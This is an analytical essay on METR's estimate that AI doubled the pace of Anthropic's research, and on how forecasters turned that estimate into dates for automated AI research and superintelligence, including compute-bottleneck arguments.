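METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, describes an experiment that does not use self-reports. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them all eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

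Because the task is fixed, extra low-value work can't inflate the result. The baseline is also work with Opus 4.6 rather than unaided work, so the full uplift on this task is presumably higher. But the study is only a pilot with a single task, whose results are easy to measure. A researcher who spends half her time on tasks like this one, and gets no extra help with the other half, would be only about 1.3 times as fast overall.

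### Experiment compute and the OpenAI survey

Karthik Tadepalli at first accepted an argument much like Cotra's. In an explainer on METR's report, he put a labour uplift of 7 into Greenblatt's model and found that AI could account for an overall speed-up of about 1.6. (The formula alone gives 2.3 for an uplift of 7, so he presumably assumed that ideas had become harder to find.) Two weeks later, in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) withdrew much of his support for this argument.

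He first objects to the assumption that experiment compute stayed on trend. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in experiment compute. If Anthropic had twice as much of it as its old trend would predict, Greenblatt's model gives an overall speed-up of 1.24 with no change in AI uplift at all. (Two to the power of 0.45 is 1.37, and two thirds of that plus one third is 1.24.)

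Tadepalli thinks such growth is extremely likely. When AI makes researchers more effective, each additional experiment is worth more, so a company that sees large gains from AI ought to spend more on experiments. He considers it "crazy" to suppose that Anthropic saw its researchers become drastically more productive and kept its experiment compute on the same trajectory. Anthropic might still have found it hard to do this, because experiments compete with training runs and paying customers for the same chips. Tadepalli is arguing from what the company had reason to do, and has no figures for what it did.

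In his follow-up of 28 November, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half by assuming that Anthropic scaled up its research compute in proportion to the uplift. With Greenblatt's exponents, if labour and experiment compute both rise 2.5-fold, software progress becomes 2.5 times as fast and the overall pace doubles. The labour uplift alone would have made the overall pace only 1.44 times as fast, accounting for 44% of the increase.

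METR's 80% might still be right as a claim about causes, if Anthropic bought the extra computing power only because AI had made its researchers more productive. But for a forecaster who wants to know how close AI is to replacing researchers, the labour uplift matters more. In this example it is 2.5, less than half of the 5.3 that Greenblatt's model requires when experiment compute stays on trend.

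Tadepalli's other main objection is that a large uplift has implications that are hard to believe. If AI made every researcher 7 times as fast, he calculates, Anthropic would rather lose either 98% of its researchers or 91% of its experiment compute than give up its frontier models. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would disagree with both claims.

The 98% figure assumes that output rises with the square root of headcount. Working 7 times as fast is then worth having 49 times as many people, so a company with AI could match its old output with a forty-ninth of its staff. Under the most generous assumption about hiring, that twice as many people get twice as much done, the figure would still be 86%. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have had the same effect, which is almost as strange. She treats this as a remarkable fact about Anthropic, whereas Tadepalli takes it as a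 sign that the estimate is wrong.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, examines how coding agents are speeding up the company's research and where they remain unreliable. According to Tadepalli, a survey of OpenAI's researchers found that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. He converts both answers into a labour uplift of about 1.3. Greenblatt's model then gives an overall speed-up of only 1.10 to 1.12.

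The question has an advantage over the emoji polls because it makes people weigh AI against something they would miss. Tadepalli also suspects that asking for multiples leads people to give large numbers, since someone who reports being 12 times as productive would hesitate to say 1,100% more productive. He admits he feels tempted too. He wrote his first review of METR's report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI, a fivefold speed-up. But that was one burst of work, and most of what he does has not sped up that much.

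However, the OpenAI researchers compared frontier models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, rather than with no AI. If GPT-5.2 made them 1.5 times as fast as they would be with no AI, a further factor of 1.3 would bring the total uplift to almost 2. OpenAI may also be getting less out of its models than Anthropic does. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3, though not by very much.

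### Where the disagreement lies

Cotra and Tadepalli both start from METR's estimate and give labour nearly the same weight in their calculations. They differ most on experiment compute. The table uses Greenblatt's formula, without diminishing returns, to show how much labour uplift various overall speed-ups would require.

| Overall speed-up to explain | Uplift needed with experiment compute on trend | Uplift needed with experiment compute at twice its trend |
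|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1.7 (AI's part, if it caused 80% of a doubling) | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| 2 (METR's central estimate) | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 12.4 | 7.1 |

The AI Futures Project uses the 1.7 in the second row. Lifland and colleagues stress, as Cotra does, that this figure is much more significant than making employees 1.7 times as productive, and the table supports this if experiment compute stayed on trend. They also caution that staff may overestimate their own uplift. If experiment compute doubled relative to trend, the required uplift is 2.1, much closer to Greenblatt's April estimate of 1.55 than to Cotra's 10.

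But extra experiments cannot plausibly reconcile the lowest estimates of labour uplift with a doubled pace. With an uplift of only 1.3, Anthropic would have needed more than five times its trend level of experiment compute to double its overall pace. More likely, METR's estimate is too high, or AI helps Anthropic's researchers considerably more than OpenAI's survey suggests. For an overall speed-up between 1.7 and 2, the table gives a labour uplift of roughly 2 to 5, which diminishing returns would raise somewhat. Cotra's figure of 10 is possible, but only if experiment compute stayed near its trend while the returns to research fell quickly.

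Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by publishing how fast its experiment compute has grown since October 2025. That figure would also help forecasters predict further speedups. A better model can increase the labour uplift further within months, whereas a company that sped up by running more experiments needs more chips to do so again.

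## How the speed-up was turned into dates for automated AI research

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project used the doubled pace to forecast when AI research would be automated. Lifland and colleagues first estimated how much of the pace was due to AI, then used several methods to predict when AI would become a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). They published in a hurry because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions.

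### From a doubling to 1.7

The group's figure for the AI-caused speed-up is 1.7 times the historical pace. It starts from METR's central estimate of a doubling and METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The obvious calculation, 80% of the increase from 1 to 2, gives 1.8. But separate causes of a speed-up usually multiply. If AI makes a company 1.5 times as fast and better data makes it 1.2 times as fast, the two together make it 1.8 times as fast, whereas adding the gains would give only 1.7. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so one way to divide up a doubling is to put each cause's share in the exponent:

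2^0.8 × 2^0.2 ≈ 1.74 × 1.15 ≈ 2

AI's part, 1.74, rounds to the group's figure. Dividing the new pace by what it would have been without AI (2 ÷ 1.2) gives 1.67, which rounds to the same figure, so the match doesn't show which calculation the group used. The two results are close at METR's central estimate, and both would be 1.2 if the true pace were 1.3 times the old one. If it were 3 times the old one, the first calculation would give 2.4 and the second 2.1.

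AI's share of the acceleration matters more. If AI caused only half of the doubling, the first calculation gives 1.4. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, gives a reason to suspect a smaller share. The industry's best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of increase also roughly doubled.

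Each company seems to have sped up once, at different times. If AI assistance had produced a second doubling on top of the one from reasoning models, the frontier should now be moving at about four times its original pace, which doesn't fit that pattern. nostalgebraist therefore asks why anyone should attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents, when it could be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

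This is a serious challenge to METR's 80% figure, because a late switch to a better training method would produce much the same chart. The figure covers only the acceleration as of October 2026, and it rests on evidence that nostalgebraist could not see. But OpenAI's steeper slope also lasted well beyond its initial jump, so Anthropic's continued fast progress a year later is not by itself evidence that AI caused the speed-up.

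### What "five months ahead of AI 2027" means

Lifland and colleagues also say that an AI-caused speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI does not speed up progress this much until about April 2027.

The comparison covers only the speed-up. Actual progress was behind most of the scenario's other numerical predictions. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on these measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, and a July update raised this to about 75%. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the same progress would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before adjusting for slower growth in training compute and staff.

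In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) finds a much larger gap in the length of task that AI can complete. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their internal work. The *AI 2027* scenario implies that AI can complete, with 80% reliability, tasks more than 110 times as long as those it completes at either company. Part of the gap arises because the scenario's figures describe tidy benchmark tasks, while the companies' data describe messier work. The data also come from two companies other than Anthropic. Even so, such a large gap makes it hard to believe that AI progress is ahead of schedule in every respect.

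The speed-up can come earlier than the scenario predicted, even while capabilities come later, if AI of a given ability helps researchers more than the scenario assumed. An early speed-up might therefore mean that AI is closer to SAR than people thought, or that AI still far from SAR is already very useful. In the second case, as much progress remains as before, but researchers are making it faster. In *Updates from METR report*, which otherwise endorses much shorter timelines, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson (2026) similarly notes that the speed-up could come from unexpectedly strong help with coding, better performance at AI research, or something else.

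### The trends that the group extended

Lifland and colleagues applied several simple methods and then their full AI Futures Model. These are the SAR dates that came out:

| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
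| Growth in the uplift that comes with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

A SAR has to match the best human researcher in research taste, the skill of choosing ideas and experiments. The first method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, in which AI gains a certain amount of research taste with each doubling of effective compute. The pace of progress therefore determines how fast taste improves. Starting from an estimate of AI's current taste, the forecaster projects this improvement forward to the date when AI matches the best human.

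The two dates differ because only one allows for uncertainty in the parameters. Both assume that progress continues at its recent rate and that AI doesn't speed it up any further. Assuming no further speed-up probably makes the dates too late, if the rest of the calculation is right. SAR would probably arrive by the end of 2027 even without further acceleration, because the recent pace is far above the historical one.

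The weak point of this forecast is the conversion from general progress to research taste. The AI Futures Model's results beyond coding automation are very sensitive to how much taste AI gains per doubling, and no standard benchmark measures taste. If AI's taste improves more slowly than its benchmark scores, the straight-line extrapolation gives dates that are too early.

**Reported uplift.** The second method extrapolates the labour uplift that Anthropic's staff report, assuming exponential growth, to the date when it reaches the level of a SAR. This method gives the latest date in the table, even though the self-reports it starts from are probably too high.

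In August, Lifland and colleagues had analyzed an earlier version of the evidence on growth, using Anthropic's surveys about coding. Reported coding uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one, the quantity the group tracks, had therefore grown twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Some of this was a one-time gain from Claude Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend on the ECI. Correcting for that lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

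Exaggeration by staff affects the reported level of uplift more than its growth rate. If staff have always overstated their gains by a similar amount, the growth between two surveys can still be about right, but a lower starting level makes the forecast date later. Suppose the uplift is really 3 instead of the 12 from the October poll. An uplift of 3 is within the range of 2 to 5 that fits METR's estimate without diminishing returns. Uplift minus one is then 2 instead of 11, which puts the forecast about two and a half doublings behind. At Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months, SAR would slip by a year, from mid-2028 to mid-2029.

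On the other hand, Lifland and colleagues think exponential growth may be too conservative an assumption. One reason is that each further percentage point of work automated adds more speed than the last. If AI did 90% of a researcher's work instantly and she did the rest at her usual speed, she would be 10 times as fast. At 95% she would be 20 times as fast, and at 99%, 100 times. Even steady automation would therefore make the uplift rise faster and faster. The method also omits any increase in the pace of AI progress itself.

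Anthropic has published a graph showing how the share of its research and development tasks at each level of automation has changed. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude, supervised by humans, led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Lifland and colleagues extended the trends in the graph and got SAR in late 2027. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated separately from Anthropic's data. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that research will plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year. He says this agrees with other methods, though agreement with the Lifland group's third method is to be expected, since both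 start from Anthropic's figures on automation.

The result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. In a rough illustration using only the two published figures, with February counted as 1%, a straight line reaches 50% in February 2027, 90% in December 2027 and 100% in February 2028. An S-shaped curve, which is common when a new technology spreads, reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% by February 2027. Two points aren't enough to choose between these curves, and the full graph has more detail, but the late-2027 dates are closer to the straight line.

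Even if these shares rose exactly as extrapolated, AI would still be some way short of SAR. Claude can lead a task while a person supervises it and corrects its mistakes, whereas a SAR would have to work without people. The tasks that Anthropic automates last are also likely to be the hardest, and a count of tasks gives no extra weight to the few decisions that determine whether a training run succeeds. On the other hand, Lifland and colleagues point out that the method doesn't account for automation speeding up the research that leads to more automation, which would bring SAR sooner.

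**Uplift per ECI point.** The fourth method links the uplift to the capability index. For years, AI's scores rose while it gave researchers little help, and then it began to help a lot within a short time, so each additional ECI point must now multiply the uplift by a larger factor than before. The group assumes this factor will keep growing at a steady rate.

A small increase in the factor by which each point multiplies the uplift makes a large difference, because the factor compounds over every point. As an invented example, suppose that Anthropic gains 29 points a year. The uplift would grow 5.4-fold in a year if each point multiplied it by 1.06, and 16-fold if each point multiplied it by 1.10.

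The two dates differ because the method extrapolates how quickly the uplift has grown, and each date assumes a different amount of uplift a year ago. If the staff's self-reports are accurate, some of the uplift already existed then, and SAR arrives in December 2027. If there was no meaningful automation a year ago, the entire increase happened within twelve months, so the uplift is growing faster and SAR arrives in July 2027. The growth in uplift is also the hardest of the trends to estimate, since it concerns a change in a growth rate over a single year.

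Davidson's toy model forecasts superintelligence rather than SAR. In the model, superintelligence arrives in about a year if AI progress can keep accelerating through better software alone, without more computing power. SAR has to come earlier, so the group takes this to mean SAR some time in 2027. Software-only acceleration is a substantial assumption, and Davidson himself thinks shortages of computing power might still slow progress later.

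Most of these dates fall in the second half of 2027, but their agreement would be more reassuring if they came from separate sources of evidence. The first method uses the recent pace of progress, the second uses Anthropic staff's self-reports, and the fourth combines similar information. The third adds Anthropic's automation data, with ratings from the company's own models. If Anthropic measured its progress incorrectly or mistook a temporary gain for a lasting one, several of the dates could shift at once.

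### Filtering the AI Futures Model

The simple methods leave out most of the effect of AI on its own development, so the group went back to the AI Futures Model to account for it. The model simulates many futures, each with its own parameter values drawn from the forecasters' distributions. AI speeds up research early in some runs and much later in others.

Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which the AI-caused speed-up matched 1.7 in November 2026, without changing the model or its parameter distributions. The median date for reaching SAR in those runs was February 2027, three months after the post.

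The filtered runs give an early date partly because they include further automation, so progress accelerates on the way to SAR, and partly because they usually start with AI that has better research taste than the simple extrapolation assumes. In the median filtered run, AI in September 2026 was as good at choosing research as a median human researcher. Without AI that capable, the model did not produce so large a speed-up. But METR did not measure research taste, and it found that Anthropic's models still mostly helped people. If the real speed-up comes mainly from fast coding and cheap experiments, the filtered runs may start too close to SAR.

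The group then added a second condition, a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. This makes SAR later, even though a run that meets both conditions had already sped up by May. Most runs that reach 1.7 in November are growing very steeply at that point, and many had a speed-up below 1.2 in May, so the second condition removes some of the steepest runs.

Two imaginary runs illustrate the effect. In the first, the pace rises from 1.1 times the historical one in May to 1.7 times in November, so the part due to AI grows sevenfold, from 0.1 to 0.7. If that part grows sevenfold again in the next six months, the pace in May 2027 is 5.9 times the historical one. In the second run, the pace rises from 1.2 to 1.7, so the part due to AI grows only three-and-a-half-fold, and the same growth over the next six months gives a pace of 3.5. The first run therefore reaches SAR sooner, even though both have the same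 pace in November.

The second condition makes the filtered forecast more credible because it uses information about growth as well as the current level. It also shows how sensitive the result is to small errors. The difference between 1.1 and 1.2 in May is far too small to measure reliably, but it changes the projected pace a year later by more than half.

### Why the old model missed the speed-up

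The filter keeps very few runs because, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, fewer than 4% of the August model's runs included such a speed-up.

Discarding the other 960 runs is right if the model is sound and the forecasters just chose poor parameter values, because the remaining runs then show which values were better. But if the model leaves out something important, so does every run. The remaining runs might reach 1.7 by combining several extreme assumptions that happen to offset the omission, and there is no particular reason to trust their dates for SAR.

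The 4% could also be a reason to doubt METR's estimate. Someone who fully trusted the August model would start with odds of 96 to 4 against AI having sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more. To make the odds even, METR's findings would have to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up were that large as if it were smaller. METR's public evidence is hardly that strong, since its own range extends down to 1.3. Lifland and colleagues had never trusted the August model that much, and they concluded that the model had been wrong.

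The forecasters looked for the error in both the model's parameter values and its structure. They describe this analysis as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. Their first leading explanation concerns coding by AI that is not quite an Automated Coder.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the current model, was less optimistic about this stage than the group's earlier work. If METR is right, that correction went at least somewhat too far.

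In August the group added another feature that slows progress in its model. Better algorithms now improve the leading AI only after a company has trained a new system with them, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. This is more realistic, since Anthropic can't benefit from a better training method before using it, but it might have contributed to the low probability of a speed-up by November. How much each change mattered is still unclear. This affects the forecast because if the model is wrong only about the stage before coding automation, SAR would come sooner, but forecasters would learn little about what follows.

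### The November forecasts

Each member of the group then gave an overall forecast that took into account factors the methods leave out. Their medians for SAR ranged from May to November 2027. All fall between the filtered model's February date and the mid-2028 date from reported uplift. Many kinds of evidence influenced the new forecasts, but the group says METR's report had the largest influence.

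The members also gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which they describe in the post as AI that can automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. Their SAR medians fall between May and November, so giving TED-AI such a high chance by the end of December implies that they think it could follow SAR within months. METR's report does not directly address this step. Tadepalli objects that the report concerns only the automation of AI research, and that people with long timelines mostly doubt the later step from automated research to AI that excels at everything else.

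Like the August forecasts, these assume no substantial, deliberate slowdown. The authors call for one in the same post, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Someone who expects a slowdown but shares their other assumptions would forecast a later date for SAR.

Mowshowitz, who had found METR's report unsurprising, accepted the direction of the change but not its full size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because forecasters at 45% and 55% hold nearly the same view, even though only the second would call a SAR "likely in 2027".

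### Cotra's compounding extrapolation

Cotra extrapolates more aggressively in a post published four days before the group's update. She argues that if the acceleration compounds, what she calls a "naive" extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, or by about November 2027. In her view, this points to much shorter timelines than *AI 2027* or most researchers outside the companies had projected.

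The argument begins with her estimate that researchers are already about ten times as fast as before. If the staff's figure of 12 is right, they now do in a month what used to take them a year. The better AI they produce speeds them up further, so the next improvement arrives sooner.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a process could finish within a year. Suppose the pace of progress takes six months to double again, and each later doubling requires the same amount of progress. Because AI is improving twice as fast after the first doubling, the second takes three months, the third a month and a half, and so on. The total never exceeds twelve months (6 + 3 + 1.5 + ...), however many doublings follow. In practice, something would limit the process before the pace became infinite, but AI might already have passed superintelligence by then.

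The result is very different if each doubling of the pace requires twice as much progress as the last, for instance because good ideas become harder to find. Every doubling then takes six months, so the pace still quadruples in a year but never becomes infinite. Neither METR's estimate of the current pace nor the size of the current uplift determines which case is closer to the truth.

### If the true pace is 1.3 or 3

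METR's range for the true pace is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Mowshowitz warns that with exponential growth, small changes in acceleration can shift dates dramatically. The following calculation only illustrates how far the date could move, and does not reproduce any forecaster's model.

The later of the two research-taste dates, September 2027, is ten months after METR's report. At twice the old pace, those ten months contain twenty months of progress at the old pace. If that is how much progress SAR still requires, then

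months until SAR = 20 ÷ pace

SAR takes a little over fifteen months at 1.3 times the old pace and less than seven months at 3 times. In the second column of dates below, the pace rises, and the amount by which it exceeds the old pace doubles every six months. In the third, the pace stays steady, but SAR is assumed to be twice as far away, at forty months of progress at the old pace.

| Pace in November 2026 | SAR if the pace stays steady | SAR if the pace keeps rising | SAR if the pace stays steady but SAR is twice as far away |
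|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | February 2028 | November 2027 | May 2029 |
| 2 times | September 2027 | June 2027 | July 2028 |
| 3 times | May 2027 | April 2027 | December 2027 |

With twenty months of progress to go, METR's uncertainty about the pace puts the earliest and latest dates for SAR about nine months apart if the pace stays constant. The lower pace delays SAR by about five months, and the higher pace brings it forward by a little over three. If the pace keeps rising, the gap between the fastest and slowest cases shrinks, because even a company that starts at a pace of 1.3 soon speeds up.

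An error in the distance can delay the forecast more than an error in the pace. At METR's central estimate, a longer distance moves SAR from September 2027 to July 2028, and this ten-month delay is twice the delay from lowering the pace to 1.3. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic trying to measure the pace, but the distance comes largely from the forecasters' own judgment of how good AI's research taste already is and how quickly it improves.

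## Whether automated AI research would lead quickly to superintelligence

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) only has to be good at AI research, so a forecast date for SAR is not a forecast date for superintelligence. Superintelligence would follow within months only if research kept accelerating after people stopped contributing to it, and the resulting AI became good at everything else too.

Mowshowitz considers it almost automatic that a company with a SAR would quickly reach TED-AI or superintelligence, because it could use the SAR to build better AI. Davidson wrote on 18 November that METR's report had strongly shortened his timeline for fully automated AI research but only moderately raised his expectation that an intelligence explosion would follow.

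### Davidson's feedback loop

Davidson asks whether AI can improve itself fast enough to keep accelerating while the amount of computing power stays fixed. He divides the process into three stages:

higher ECI → more research labour → more total research effort → higher ECI

He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he used to think. Anthropic's models gained about two years' worth of ordinary progress on the ECI in the period METR studied, and he would have expected so much extra labour (in quality as well as quantity) to require a much larger gain. If each ECI point adds that much labour, the next few points should add a lot more. However, this assumes METR's findings are correct. If the true labour uplift is closer to 2x than 10x, the first stage is not much stronger than he used to think.

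The second stage depends on how much a shortage of compute for experiments slows researchers down, and Davidson considers it only slightly stronger than before. Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. In an earlier version of the post, from 12 November, he wrote that the evidence ruled out strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. The current, more cautious wording is better because METR did not rule out faster growth in experiment compute.

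At the third stage, research effort turns into better AI. Davidson now thinks this stage is a bit stronger than he did before, because some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, so the same effort achieved more. In the earlier version he gave reinforcement learning as an example. If AI caused most of the acceleration, easier progress explains little of it, so the change in his view is small.

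Sceptics who doubt that AI sped up Anthropic's research still have to explain why progress got faster. If research became more productive for some other reason, that also makes a self-sustaining loop more likely. In the later version, Davidson added an exception for cases where hiring or experiment compute grew much faster than before. Tadepalli believes experiment compute did grow that way, and if he is right, none of the three stages has to be much stronger than Davidson originally thought. A single lucky discovery is also weak evidence about the third stage, because reinforcement learning may have made progress easier for a year without making the next discovery easier to find.

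Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but is far from overwhelming, and that it "could still go either way". He says he is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project seems to be.

### When progress feeds on itself

If a company's stock of chips stays the same, its AI can improve only through better software. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, or better ones, which then produce the next improvement. Progress accelerates only if each round of improvement leads to a larger one.

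Suppose that every round takes the same time and the first makes the software 10% more efficient. In one case each gain is 1.2 times the last, and in the other it is only 0.8 times the last:

- **Growing:** 10%, 12%, 14.4%, 17.3%, 20.7%, ...
- **Fading:** 10%, 8%, 6.4%, 5.1%, 4.1%, ...

AI does all the research in both cases. After ten rounds, the software is about 9.5 times as efficient as at the start in the growing case, but only about 1.5 times in the fading case.

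Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expresses the condition with a number called *r*:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

If research inputs double in a year and algorithmic efficiency also doubles, *r* is 1. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1, when the feedback is stronger than the diminishing returns from ideas getting harder to find. Researchers estimate *r* from past years, when companies added both staff and computing power. In a software-only explosion, only the labour would grow. A high past value of *r* therefore predicts an explosion only if labour can largely substitute for chips, which is why the second stage of Davidson's loop matters so much.

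Davidson illustrates the difference with a chart of the year after automation. Where *r* is above 1, software efficiency rises sharply within five to eight months and passes a million times its starting value. Where *r* is below 1, it rises slowly. He made up the specific numbers, so the chart shows how sharply the outcomes diverge, but the five to eight months is not a forecast. Similarly, the one year to superintelligence in the toy model that Lifland and colleagues cite is an estimate of how long an explosion would take if it happened, not of how likely one is.

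In the 12 November version of his post, Davidson expected automated research to make AI progress two to three times faster, even if progress never accelerated beyond that. He thought people could not cope with that pace either.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study published in August 2026, concludes that runaway growth, in which capability approaches infinity at a fixed date, is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It requires the time taken by each round of AI improvement to shrink rapidly towards zero. Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming runaway growth.

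Ten rounds of the growing sequence above take ten months if each lasts one month, but two and a half years if each lasts three months. A company cannot shorten the rounds indefinitely if it has to train a new model before it can benefit from a better algorithm. METR measured the pace of progress at Anthropic, not the length of a round, and the two could change at different rates.

### How far computing power would limit the speed-up

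Economists often argue that a shortage of computing power would end an intelligence explosion early, because research labour and computing power for experiments are complements. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an illustration in which the elasticity of substitution between them is about 0.83, slightly below the Cobb-Douglas value of 1. In that case, even an unlimited supply of vastly superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

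The table compares this formula with Cobb-Douglas, giving labour and experiment compute equal weight and keeping experiment compute on its old trend.

| Speed of software progress, relative to the old pace | Labour uplift needed under Cobb-Douglas | Labour uplift needed with a ceiling of about 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| 5 times | 25 | 55 |
| 10 times | 100 | 810 |
| 30 times | 900 | 2.7 billion |

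METR's evidence belongs in the first row, where the two formulas give 6.3 and 7.7. That difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty about Anthropic's labour uplift. The evidence conflicts only with much stricter limits. For example, if the elasticity were below about 0.6, software progress could never reach three times its old pace, but Cotra thinks it may already have done so. This conflict disappears if Anthropic sped up by giving its researchers more compute for experiments.

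Davidson finds the milder limits plausible. He thinks computing power might cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and no measurement from October could test that. The level of the cap would also matter a great deal. At five times today's pace, a company would make five years of software progress in one year, which may or may not be enough to get from SAR to superintelligence.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the loop would run for long enough. He debated Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in an episode published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil said they differed mainly over the "software-only singularity", in which AI makes ever more efficient use of a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data, apart from what AI generates itself. For the loop to produce something like ten years of progress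 in six months, he said, it has to continue through many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out. He does not rule this out, but he thinks the existing evidence is too thin to make it likely.

Ten years of progress in six months is 20 times the ordinary pace. If software normally accounts for two thirds of AI progress and training compute stops growing, software progress would have to be 30 times as fast as before. The labour needed for that depends heavily on the formula, as the table's last row shows. Under Cobb-Douglas, it is 900 times the original amount, which a data centre full of fast AI researchers might conceivably provide. If the speed-up has a ceiling of about 30, it is billions of times the original amount, so the explosion Erdil describes would in practice never happen, although a slower one still could.

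Kokotajlo replied that progress would probably accelerate a lot once AI had fully automated research, though he conceded some uncertainty. METR's report supports his view of the start of that process, since it makes it more likely that AI can speed up research substantially. But METR observed only one doubling, at a company where people still directed the work and the number of chips was growing. Erdil's objection is about what happens many doublings later with a fixed number of chips, so the report hardly affects it.

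### Algorithms that need larger models

Innovations that work better at larger scale would also help less during an intelligence explosion on a fixed number of chips. Davidson's example is mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a neural network works on any given piece of text. In his invented figures, it makes training 1.1 times as efficient at a small scale and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger.

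A company whose training compute stayed fixed would get only the smaller gain, so estimates of *r* based on past progress are too high. Davidson has changed his mind about how much this matters. In September, he suggested in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve *r*, which he thought could very plausibly prevent a software-only explosion. By 26 November he considered the effect small, because he guesses that AI companies measure their progress from one model to the next, and training compute grows only moderately in between.

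In his example, a company trains its 2026 model with three times as much computing power as it used in 2025. Matching that model with the old algorithms would have taken ten times the 2025 amount, so the company credits its new algorithms with a gain of about 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a model with the new algorithms at the 2025 scale. Matching that smaller model with the old algorithms would take 2.5 times as much computing power, so the gain is 2.5.

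Growth rates depend on the logarithm of the gain, and the logarithm of 2.5 is about a quarter smaller than that of 3.3. An estimated *r* of 1.2 would therefore fall to about 0.9, and progress fades rather than accelerates when *r* is below 1. Davidson's numbers are made up, and the true correction may be smaller. But if *r* is close to 1, even a small correction would change whether progress accelerates or fades, and nobody outside the companies knows whether *r* is that close.

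METR could not test this at Anthropic because the company's training compute kept growing at about its old rate, so new algorithms still benefited from larger training runs. Davidson gives only a little weight to METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck over the next year. He wants AI companies to publish how well their new algorithms perform at earlier scales. In Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), he and his colleague James Tillman also argue for publishing the data that would settle these questions.

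### From AI research to everything else

A company could automate AI research, see it accelerate, and still not have AI that can run a hospital or win a court case. Tadepalli points out that it is mostly the step from automated research to these wider abilities that people with long timelines doubt. They expect something outside research to hold AI back, such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, TED-AI is another milestone that faster AI research will reach. Tadepalli finds it plausible that poorly defined tasks could be a bottleneck, though he says he has not studied the question enough to take a firm position.

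AI learns most easily where it can practise and quickly find out how it did. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* contrasts real-world tasks with games, in which an AI can try billions of variations and see what raises its score. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess after four hours of such training. Nobody can run a merger negotiation a billion times, and its outcome may not be clear for years. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, so its report gives people who already expected AI to struggle with other tasks no reason to change their minds.

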